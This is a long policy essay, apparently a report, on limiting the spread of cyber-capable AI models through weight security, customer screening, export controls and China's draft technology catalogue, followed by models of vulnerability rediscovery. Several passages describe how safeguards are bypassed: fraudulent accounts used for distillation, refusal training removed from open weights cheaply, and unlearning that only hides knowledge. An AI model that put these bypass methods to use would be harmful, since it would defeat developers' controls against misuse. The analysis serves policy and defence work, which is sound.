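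The public record does not show that anyone has stolen the weights of Mythos. SK Telecom had permission to use the model and did so through Anthropic's service. The claim about a China-linked group rests on one source and concerns access to the model rather than theft of its weights. AI Chief's *China suspected of Mythos breach* repeats a report that members of a group on the chat service Discord used Mythos for two weeks before Anthropic noticed. If that is true, Anthropic failed to control accounts and could end the access by closing them. A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

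### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model (the *teacher*) a large set of questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model (the *student*) on the rest. For each answer the student adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the teacher's t-th word and p is the probability the student gave it. The loss L falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Someone who holds the teacher's weights can also copy the probabilities it gave to every other word, which is much more informative. A customer of a hosted model usually sees only the words, and needs more examples to make up for it.

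In January 2025, DeepSeek measured how well one model can learn from another's outputs, using its own model R1 as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The trained model scored 72.6% on an American mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without a teacher, and it scored 47.0%.

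Anthropic made the largest public accusation of distillation in February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

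The three companies gave no immediate public reply to Anthropic. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge from OpenAI in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages used in the first stage of training could have contained some. Outsiders would need the training data to check this claim, and Anthropic's account records to check its count.

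If the figures are right, MiniMax collected far more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment, and DeepSeek collected only 150,000 exchanges. Those exchanges could have helped with specific skills but are unlikely to explain the general quality of DeepSeek's models.

It is harder to say how much cyber skill distillation transfers. Ordinary coding answers teach a student model to read programs and plan long tasks, which also helps an attacker. Advanced exploits are harder to distil because the public versions of American models are built to refuse requests for them. Developers also have less need for a teacher model here, since a model can practise on test machines and learn from whether each exploit works.

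GLM-5.3 shares a base model with GLM-5.2, so its large gain in writing exploits came from later training. Z.ai was not among the companies Anthropic named in February. To learn mainly from Mythos's exploits, Z.ai would have needed a large supply of them, which only vetted partners could get openly. Practice on test machines seems a more likely explanation. If so, stopping distillation would slow Chinese models' general progress more than their progress at writing exploits.

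### Screening customers

A developer that hosts its model can refuse a customer, but it first has to know who the customer is. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to show a government identity document before building products on certain advanced models. A document can establish that a person exists and where they come from, but not whom they work for.

Nationality is even harder to establish than identity. The June order used a legal definition of foreign persons that excludes US permanent residents, so a Canadian passport doesn't show whether its holder is covered. A bank may also have one contract for thousands of employees whose status only the bank knows. Companies now have to consider whether they need internal checks on their users' nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

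Resellers also make hosted access harder to control. Many firms build a frontier model into their own product, and the developer sees the firm's account but often not the people using it. A reseller may be careless about its customers or may deliberately serve people whom the developer has banned. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS has dealt with a similar problem for rented chips by expecting exporters to keep records of a data centre's customer checks. This is manageable for a business with a few hundred large customers, but it would be harder for a model developer, which can have millions of users, many of them paying $20 a month.

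On a large service where few accounts are false, even a good screening system flags mostly honest users. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 10 million accounts are false, and its system flags 90% of the false accounts and 1% of the honest ones. It will miss 1,000 false accounts and flag 9,000, but it will also flag 99,900 honest ones, so about 92% of the flagged accounts will be honest.

How much those 1,000 matter depends on what the state wants. Distillation takes many exchanges, and a developer can look for that volume of use. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens at an average of 2,000 each. One of AISI's attempts on The Last Ones used 100 million tokens, less than a two-hundredth as much, so an intelligence service with one target in mind can look like any busy software company.

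Developers therefore also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate misuse, and admits that this causes real problems with customers. A law firm or hospital may be unable to let Anthropic keep its data.

Developers vet each organisation before giving it access to their least restricted models. This is the strongest form of screening, but it weakens as the number of partners grows. If each of 150 partners independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, there is a 78% chance that at least one will do so within a year. Large companies with good security might do better than 1%, but a foreign intelligence service would presumably target the least secure partner first.

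### What a determined state loses, and who else pays

Controls on one model can't delay a state for longer than it takes to get a similar model elsewhere. In 2026 that wait was a little over four months for writing exploits, judging by GLM-5.3, and longer for multistage attacks.

Within that limit, securing the weights is probably the best of these controls. It keeps a rival from running the newest model without safeguards, and honest customers hardly notice. The developer bears the burden, partly because its researchers work more slowly when fewer of them can access the weights. But security at RAND's level 3 will not keep out a leading intelligence service, and a service that can steal one model can probably steal the next, so the delay depends on companies reaching level 4 or better.

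Vetting customers for models like Mythos 5 also makes access somewhat harder for a determined state, which has to compromise a partner or fool the vetters instead of opening an account. The drawback is that small and foreign organisations may wait longest for approval. Monitoring for bulk use is less of a burden and can slow distillation, although it sometimes flags researchers who run large experiments.

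Ordinary identity checks should stop some criminals and make access harder for banned companies. They are unlikely to stop an intelligence service, which routinely creates false identities. They also exclude legitimate users who don't have the required documents.

Banning users by nationality worked worst. The June directive kept Fable 5 from Chinese intelligence for 18 days, but only because it kept the model from everyone. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, thinks the order hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. Better nationality checks would have let Americans keep using the model, but a foreign attacker could still have switched to another one.

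## Export controls when several countries can supply a model

An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 could download a Chinese model the same day, and no US order could have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from offering one. A control on a model works only until a capable supplier beyond its reach offers something similar. If outside supplier i does so on date Tᵢ, the control stops working on the earliest of these dates, min Tᵢ.

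This makes some partners much more valuable than others. Suppose the United States withholds a model that a Chinese developer will match in four months and a French one in twelve (the French figure is invented). If France joins the control, the Chinese model still arrives after four months. If China joins instead, the control lasts eight months longer. Amodei's group of democracies is therefore better suited to controlling chips than models. A chip control needs Dutch cooperation because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But no democracy outside the United States seems to have been the closest to matching Mythos Preview.

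If a supplier outside the export controls sells only hosted access to its model, its government can later cut customers off. Once the supplier publishes the model's weights, export controls can no longer keep that level of cyber capability from other states, though they may still restrict access to a stronger model.

Governments have more influence than individual companies over whether dangerous models are published. If ten companies each had an independent 10% chance of publishing one in a given year, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But a government can bind all the companies on its territory at once, so Chinese policy matters more than the intentions of any one Chinese developer.

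### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States faced a harder version of this problem with encryption. It worried that adversaries would send messages it could not read, so until 1996 the State Department licensed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could fairly easily export software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion (2^40) possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on a network of university workstations. The 128-bit keys in some American versions of the same products would have taken 2^88 times as much work.

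Foreign buyers could get strong encryption outside the United States. In 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. Under American export rules, an item meets the test of *foreign availability* if a non-American source offers something of comparable quality in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective. President Clinton had exempted encryption from this test in 1996, when he moved commercial encryption products to the Commerce Department's list. He reasoned in his order that exports could harm national security even where similar foreign products existed.

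American export rules kept weak encryption on many foreign computers long after better products were available, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. But many of those computers belonged to people the United States had no reason to spy on. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys.

The controls also faced legal challenges. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that the licensing system unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. No final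 ruling struck down the controls, so the lawsuits were probably one of several pressures to change the rules, along with foreign competition and the needs of online commerce.

New rules in January 2000 let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could put open source code online after notifying the government.

The comparison between encryption and AI models fails in several ways. Strong encryption came from 35 countries, but leading models come from two, so an agreement that covers every important supplier is at least conceivable. A government that had a good cipher in 1999 could also keep using it for many years, whereas a government that downloads a cyber-capable model will want a better one within months. It will then have to go back to the suppliers, who can refuse.

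The free-speech argument would also be weaker, because nobody can read a file of weights the way programmers read source code. In any case, it would not help a Chinese developer whose own government forbade publication.

The foreign-availability test is still useful. By the autumn of 2026, a control on Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits would have been hard to justify, since GLM-5.3 was comparable and anyone could copy it. A control on GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved Zero Energy in every run, would have been much easier to justify. A government that takes the test seriously therefore has to keep extending controls to newer models and lifting them from older ones.

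### What remains to control after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a step that users can't easily avoid and that few suppliers provide. Someone who wants to use published weights has to get the file and find machines to run it on, so these two steps are the obvious candidates for chokepoints.

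Controlling a model's weights is a poor way to limit its spread. An essay in Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The essay still argues that governments should find a way to restrict dangerous open-weight models, because a safety review has little effect if a model that fails it can be published anyway. Any such restriction has to take effect before publication.

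Companies that run open models for others are easier to regulate. Z.ai, for example, sells through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The United States could require Amazon to check who uses Z.ai's models and for what. This might hinder a criminal group without its own hardware, but an intelligence service would presumably use its own machines.

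A state would need few chips to run Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion *parameters*, the numbers that make up its weights. In a common compressed format that uses four bits per parameter, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Each Nvidia H200 chip has 0.141 terabytes of memory, so ten chips would just hold the model, and two standard servers of eight chips each would leave memory free for running it. Sixteen chips is about 2% of the threshold in the November rule on rented computing. To keep 16 chips from a state, a control would have to keep them from almost everyone in that state.

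Chip controls can still affect how many copies of a model run, whether the user can retrain it, and how soon the next one appears. An essay in Just Security concedes that controls on chipmaking equipment cause real delays, but argues that no export control can now decide who leads in AI, because open weights have spread the technology across every continent. That may be right, but giving defenders a few extra months is a less ambitious goal, and a control can be worth having for that alone.

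Khawam's claim holds up best for the step from one model to the next. Export controls can do little about a model already on a state's own servers.

Another essay in Just Security predicts that controls on open-source models will be porous, and recommends instead assessing the risks of each model and choosing a suitable way to release it. Only the Chinese government can require this for the leading open-weight models.

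### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue that governs Chinese technology exports. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to a guide by a Beijing law firm, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

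The prohibited group includes AI-assisted network attacks and the use of AI to generate or alter malicious code. It also includes AI agents for certain highly sensitive settings and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". Several entries refer to critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need a licence. The law firm explains that the draft restricts it less because it can serve defence as well as attack.

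This is close to the distinction the American security specialists drew in June, and it has the same weakness, since a general model good at finding flaws is now often good at exploiting them. The draft doesn't make clear when such a model would count as prohibited attack technology. That may depend on whether the developer designed it mainly for sensitive targets, which would exempt most general models.

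A separate entry requires a licence to export the core technology of the most capable large models. It covers weights, important checkpoints (saved versions from partway through training), source code, architecture and methods of training and running the model. A model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests, explained by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology:

- its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it;
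- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The ranking can be for overall performance, specialised skills, amount of use, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't specify who should do the ranking, and ranking bodies often disagree. A narrow first place might therefore be enough.

The computing test uses the same threshold as the abandoned American rule of 2025, 10^26 operations, and as of 20 October it covered no models. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

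Chinese developers often stay well below the computing threshold even with very large models, because they use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters active at a time and D is the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, and its name indicates that about 95 billion are active. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, training took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, compared with more than 4 × 10^26 if all its parameters had been active. The size test therefore covers such a model even though its training falls below the computing threshold.

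### What the draft does to open weights and hosted access

China's Ministry of Commerce would not treat access to a restricted model through a programming interface, a website or an app as an export. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a reprint of the ministry's answers to reporters, explains that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines would count as an export. So would installing it on the developer's own cloud abroad, but that could get an automatic licence.

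The June directive restricted hosted access, whereas MOFCOM would leave hosted access unrestricted and control the weights. MOFCOM's approach fits the technology better, but it gives little protection against an attacker who opens an account to use the hosted model.

The draft is less strict on open weights than some headlines suggested. It doesn't cover technology that companies have already made public through open source or research papers. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry describes as more or less "file and go". These licences are for technologies that need one, so they wouldn't obviously help a developer whose model officials considered prohibited attack technology.

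There is reason to expect China to use the catalogue for bargaining, although MOFCOM said it was following international practice and not targeting any country. The Straits Times reports that China added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok. ChinaTalk describes recent additions as a way of turning China's dominance in some technologies into leverage. The motive may not matter much for the spread of attack tools, because a rule adopted to protect Chinese industry can still keep model weights off the internet. Such a rule will probably last only as long as it suits the industry.

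The ministry took comments on the catalogue changes until 15 November, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the changes as a draft. But companies have had to register exports since 16 October, and this duty will continue until the final catalogue takes effect. They must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, and in any other case the ministry specifies. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

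Registration, which isn't the same as permission, lets the government learn who is sending what to whom before it makes the final rules. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open-source releases. Exporters have to decide for themselves whether a release counts.

### Kimi K3 under the draft

Kimi K3 is an easy case on size and a complicated one in practice.

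| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Below, on current estimates | Below, on current estimates |
| 2 trillion parameters | Above, at 2.8 trillion | Below |
| World's top ten on some measure | Likely | Likely |

Under the draft, Moonshot would need a licence to give a foreign company Kimi K3's unpublished checkpoints or training code, but not the model's weights, because they are already public. If Moonshot published a successor of the same size, it would need a licence for the new weights but could probably get one automatically.

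A model's size is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in November, yet no Z.ai model has reached 2 trillion parameters. The draft rule would cover a similar model only through its ranking or the cyber entries. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can also stop just below 2 trillion, or rush out a larger model before the rule is final. More models will probably exceed 2 trillion parameters anyway. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion.

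### Restraint among Chinese developers

Some Chinese companies limited what they released before any final rule required them to. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest version of its main Qwen model without publishing the weights.

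Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber skill, and soon their biological skill, would reach a level where "it's actually possible to do harm". The companies also had other reasons. The export proposal was a month old, and officials had said they were speeding up safety standards. In October the security company CrowdStrike had reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which is bad publicity for any Chinese developer with foreign customers. Alibaba can also earn more from a model that customers have to rent.

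These decisions matter only if nearly all the strong developers make them. Ding and Anderson report no similar step by DeepSeek, whose models they describe as particularly popular with hackers. Older models also remain available. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks that Irregular gave it. An attacker can use GLM-5.3 instead of Hy4, so weakening a model slows the spread of only those skills that exceed GLM-5.3's.

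### Whether the skill stays out

A developer can weaken a model's offensive skill in different ways, and some last much longer than others.

The easiest safeguard is to train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023 researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Tech Policy Press argues that this is no reason to leave safeguards out, since people can get around a closed model's safeguards too. That's a fair point, but a closed model's developer can notice the attempt and fix the problem.

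A developer can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several methods for doing this. They retrained the models on some of the facts that should have been removed, then asked about others. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

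Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. The models stayed poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive cyber material in this way was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but "not perfect".

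I expect filtering dangerous material out of the training data to work less well for cyber than for biology, because a model can practise hacking on a test machine but has no similar way to practise growing a virus. Most of what an exploit writer needs is also ordinary programming knowledge, which no developer will leave out.

Later training made GLM-5.3 much better than GLM-5.2, which gives some idea of what retraining can do. A state that downloaded a weakened model could try something similar. It would need skilled staff, many practice targets and probably far more than the 16 chips that can run Kimi K3, so chip controls might cause a real delay. A criminal group would find retraining harder still. The best way to find out how long the delay would last is to give an outside team a weakened model's weights and a fixed budget, and measure how much skill the team restores.

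### How dependent states respond

Chinese restraint may mean that a government without a frontier developer faces fewer attackers with strong tools, but it may also leave that government with less to fall back on if American models are cut off again. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses whose work stopped mid-task when Anthropic switched its models off in June. A government that has seen this will want a model it can keep running.

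Downloading open weights is the quickest way to replace a model restricted by export controls. Within days of the June directive, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any company run it, and advertised it as free of borders, according to an essay in Lawfare. At about the same time, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Both models must have been in preparation before the directive, so it didn't prompt their development, but it did make that week a good time to attract users.

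This option is cheap. At $3 per chip-hour, renting the 16 chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 costs about $420,000 a year. A ministry would need more than one copy, and people to test the model for hidden faults and connect it to the ministry's own systems, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

But downloaded weights become outdated. A state that relies on Qwen needs Alibaba to keep publishing new models, and Alibaba has just withheld its newest flagship. Woodward and Rogoyski relay a warning that Beijing might restrict future models if, for example, someone used Chinese ones against Chinese interests. Announcement No. 48 would give it a convenient way to do so. The announcement would also require a licence for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which defenders want. The state would depend on Beijing's permission instead of another foreign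 government's, though it could keep the models it had already downloaded.

Neighbouring countries can share the cost of a more ambitious project. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That is enough hardware to attempt a serious model, but the members would have to agree on who runs the project and who can use the model during a crisis. Most of the chips would still have to come from American companies, so pooling reduces dependence on American models more than dependence on American export policy.

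Training a national model alone gives a government the most control, but few governments can afford to do it every year. Finding skilled people may be less of an obstacle than it used to be. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017. Some of those who stay away could work on models elsewhere, but they would still need chips.

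Export controls can quickly create organisations that adapt Chinese weights, as Rio did. Whether these count as new suppliers depends on how the term is defined. They add users and perhaps some useful local skills, but most would have nothing new to adapt if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

Creating a supplier that can train a frontier model from scratch takes much longer. Europe committed money to its Galileo satellite navigation system in 2002 and offered the first services in 2016. The satellites then stayed useful for years, but a developer that matches the frontier has to pay for another model almost at once to keep up. Britain's planned sovereign model would shorten the time an American control is effective only if it arrived before the next Chinese model.

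## What changes when many states search for the same flaws

As more states become able to run a model like GLM-5.3, it becomes more likely that two of them will find the same flaw. Suppose an intelligence service finds a missing password check in an office gateway. If it tells the vendor, the vendor can fix the flaw for everyone, including rival states. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to enter foreign networks, but the same gateways in its own country's hospitals and ministries stay open to anyone else who finds it. The service's decision depends heavily on how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw.

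### How two governments handle the choice

American agencies that learn of an unpublished flaw submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several departments decide whether to tell the vendor. In the talk *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon (2017) lists the interests at stake as defence, commerce, international partnerships, and a combined category of intelligence, law enforcement and operations. Under the charter that the White House published in 2017, the officials try to reach agreement and vote if they cannot. Each year they reconsider the flaws they have kept secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has more use for secret flaws than almost any other organisation, provides the secretariat.

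The government reported that the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but did not say how many it kept secret. OpenAI's model confirmed 948 flaws in Linux in a single run, so a board that discusses flaws one at a time could not keep up with an agency that ran such searches regularly. The board would have to make rules for whole classes of flaws, or leave most decisions to the agency that found them.

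Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products there to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also forbid disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Late in 2021, Alibaba's cloud company reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company because it had not told the ministry promptly.

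The ministry can use these reports to warn Chinese organisations, but it also shares them with other agencies. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had helped Chinese state hackers get more zero-days, but it inferred this from a rise in their use of zero-days, which could have had other causes. A vendor often needs weeks to write a patch, so a company that sells in China may have to tell Beijing about a flaw well before it can protect its customers. An American agency that reports a flaw to such a company can't be sure that only defenders will benefit at first.

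AI models could greatly increase this flow of reports. Mosk found no sign that China responded to Mythos Preview by publishing fewer flaws, which is a separate worry. Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and the share that outside bodies published did not change.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The best evidence on secret flaws comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study based on the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them. The records covered about 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, which RAND thought were fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might hold. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stockpile in the median year, 0.87% in the median 90-day period, and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

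RAND also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, which is shorter than the 5.76% figure would suggest. If flaws become public at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years means a rate of about 0.145 a year, and 13.5% of them would become public within a year. The two estimates use somewhat different sets of exploits. The median also gives little weight to bad years, and the yearly figures varied a lot (the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points). An agency that planned on a risk of 6% a year might therefore be underestimating it by half.

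In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a higher figure from public records. They counted how many of 2,679 serious flaws at least two independent parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 3.5% |
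| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These revised figures correct the first version of the study, which counted some reports twice because either Google's automated testing system or one person had filed several reports of the same flaw in Chrome.

Few people report a flaw once a patch is out, so the records mostly cover the time between the first report and the patch. That may be only a week for an open-source project. In Android, a second party had reported 13.9% of the flaws within a month. If that rate had continued with no patches, the figure after a year would have been 83%. The true figure is presumably much lower, because people find the easiest flaws first, but these records can't show how much lower.

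Record-keeping also affects how many rediscoveries the study counts. Heartbleed, a severe flaw in OpenSSL, sat in the code for years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so the study doesn't count Heartbleed as a rediscovery. Some of the reports it does count may not be fully independent, though, since researchers follow each other's work and look in the same places.

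Who was searching probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. People who report flaws to vendors often use automated tools, while exploit writers look for flaws they can use and may search by hand. How hard a flaw is to find matters too. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, told Herr and colleagues that its clients received duplicate reports for 16.9% of the most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one level down. Rediscovery may therefore be rarer for the flaws that intelligence services value most.

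There is very little direct evidence about the flaws that governments hold. The NSA tools leaked by the Shadow Brokers included five serious flaws, one of which someone else had already found and used. That is a rediscovery rate of 20%, but the sample is tiny and may not be typical. The leak also shows that a government can lose a secret flaw through theft, which rediscovery rates don't count.

Experts drew opposite conclusions from the two studies, though both can be right given the numbers each relied on. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the flaws the NSA holds. Herr told CyberScoop that with rediscovery rates as high as he had found, the government should keep fewer flaws or review them more strictly.

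Neither study covers searches by modern AI models, and nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for them. Mosk's data provide some indirect evidence. Firms with Mythos Preview disclosed more than twice as many flaws relative to Chinese firms, yet Mosk found no increase in the number that attackers exploited. Attackers were therefore probably not already using the additional flaws much, but they may have held some in reserve or used some without anyone noticing.

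### Adding more states

To see how the number of states matters, suppose that N states search for flaws and that each finds a given flaw at a rate of λ a year. If one state already holds the flaw, the other N − 1 together find it at a rate of (N − 1)λ. The chance that at least one of them finds it within a year is

1 − exp(−(N − 1)λ)

Now suppose nobody has found the flaw yet, and a defender, such as the vendor, finds flaws at a rate of μ a year. The chance that the defender finds it before any of the N states is the defender's share of the total rate:

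μ / (μ + Nλ)

The table uses μ = 1, so the defender would take a year on average to find the flaw.

| λ | Another state finds a secret flaw within a year: 1 other state | 10 other states | Defender finds a flaw first: 1 attacker | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 6% | 45% | 94% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 95% | 77% | 25% |

These numbers are only illustrative. The lower λ resembles RAND's yearly figure, but RAND measured how often anyone found a flaw and made it public. The rate for a single foreign state could be much lower. It could also be higher, because RAND could not count states that found the same flaw and kept it secret.

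Even so, the formulas show that if better models make everyone search five times as fast, μ and λ both rise fivefold and the defender is just as likely as before to find a flaw first. The defender's chances get worse when more states start searching, or when attackers' search speeds up more than the defender's. A defender has to search ten times as fast to keep the same odds against ten states as against one.

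If everyone searches faster, the defender still benefits in one way, because attackers have less time to use the flaws they find. With ten attackers, μ = 1 and λ = 0.3, attackers hold the average flaw for nine months before the defender finds it. There is a 75% chance that an attacker finds the flaw first, and the defender then takes another year on average. If everyone searches five times as fast, the nine months fall to less than two. Writing and installing a patch takes additional time, which faster search does not shorten.

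A patch also removes more weapons when more states have found the flaw. If ten states each search at λ = 0.3 for two years, an average of 4.5 of them will have found a given flaw that the defender hasn't. At λ = 0.06, only about one will. If the vendor then fixes the flaw, each of those states loses a way into the computers whose owners install the fix.

### When states use similar models

The formulas assume that each state searches independently, which is unlikely if several have downloaded the same weights. A model may be good at finding one kind of flaw but likely to miss another, and every state that uses it will share these strengths and weaknesses. Distillation could also make models from different developers more alike.

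Suppose that a model can find only a fifth of flaws, each at a rate of 0.3 a year, and never finds the rest. The average rate is still 0.06. But with ten other states using this model, the chance that at least one of them finds a given secret flaw within a year is 19%, instead of 45%. The flaws they do find will more often be known to several states at once. A state with its own, unusual model could then keep many of its flaws secret for a long time, while states that all use GLM-5.3 would continue to find each other's.

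The limited evidence on how much models overlap in the flaws they find is mixed. Anthropic says several other models could find the flaws behind the June directive, but those may have been easy to find. In Firefox, Mythos found many flaws that an earlier model had missed, which suggests less overlap. This also means that λ isn't constant. A flaw that only the strongest model can find may stay hidden from other states for months, then become discoverable by all of them in the week that someone publishes the weights of a similar model.

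Similarity between models helps defenders only if they search for flaws too. A vendor that checks its program with the model attackers use should find most of the flaws they would find. Otherwise, many states may end up holding the same flaw.

### What happens as both sides search more

Amodei's hope that the flaws will run out has some support from theory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled an attacker and a defender who both search a program with a fixed number of flaws, F. If the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, chosen at random, the attacker can expect to have

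A × (F − D) / F

flaws that the defender has missed. When both sides find the same number, this rises until each has found half of the flaws, and then falls to zero. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so a larger search by both gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found so many that the attacker has trouble finding anything else. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender in the end.

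The original model has one attacker. To extend it to several states, assume that each finds as many flaws as the defender does, independently of the others. If everyone finds a share u of the flaws, the share that at least one of N attackers holds and the defender has missed is

(1 − (1 − u)^N) × (1 − u)

For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

| Share of flaws each party finds | Zero-days held by 1 attacker | Zero-days held by at least one of 10 attackers |
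|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 381 |
| 20% | 160 | 714 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 |

Having many attackers is most dangerous when the defender and each attacker have found only a small share of the flaws. If each has found 5%, ten attackers together hold eight times as many zero-days as one. If each has found 90%, the number of attackers hardly matters, because the defender has left so little for any of them to find. A defender who can't prevent more states from getting these models therefore has a strong reason to search thoroughly, and a half-finished search may leave attackers with many flaws.

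It isn't clear where real software falls in this table. Before people used AI models to search for flaws, different finders found few of the same ones, which suggested that most programs were near the top. RAND describes a dispute between the security experts Bruce Schneier, who thought flaws were plentiful, and Dan Geer, who thought they were scarce enough for the US government to buy up most of those on the market.

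Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, argued that finding and fixing flaws did little to disarm attackers, because they were unlikely to find the same flaws as a defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for small searches, but their model implies that it no longer holds once the defender finds a large share of the flaws.

Their model makes three simplifying assumptions: the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, each extra unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none are left, and nobody adds new flaws. They found that the basic pattern still holds if flaws get harder to find as the search goes on, or if the two sides tend to find the same ones. Such overlap favours the defender. They suggested in 2019 that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, and thought that automation could therefore help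 either side in the short run.

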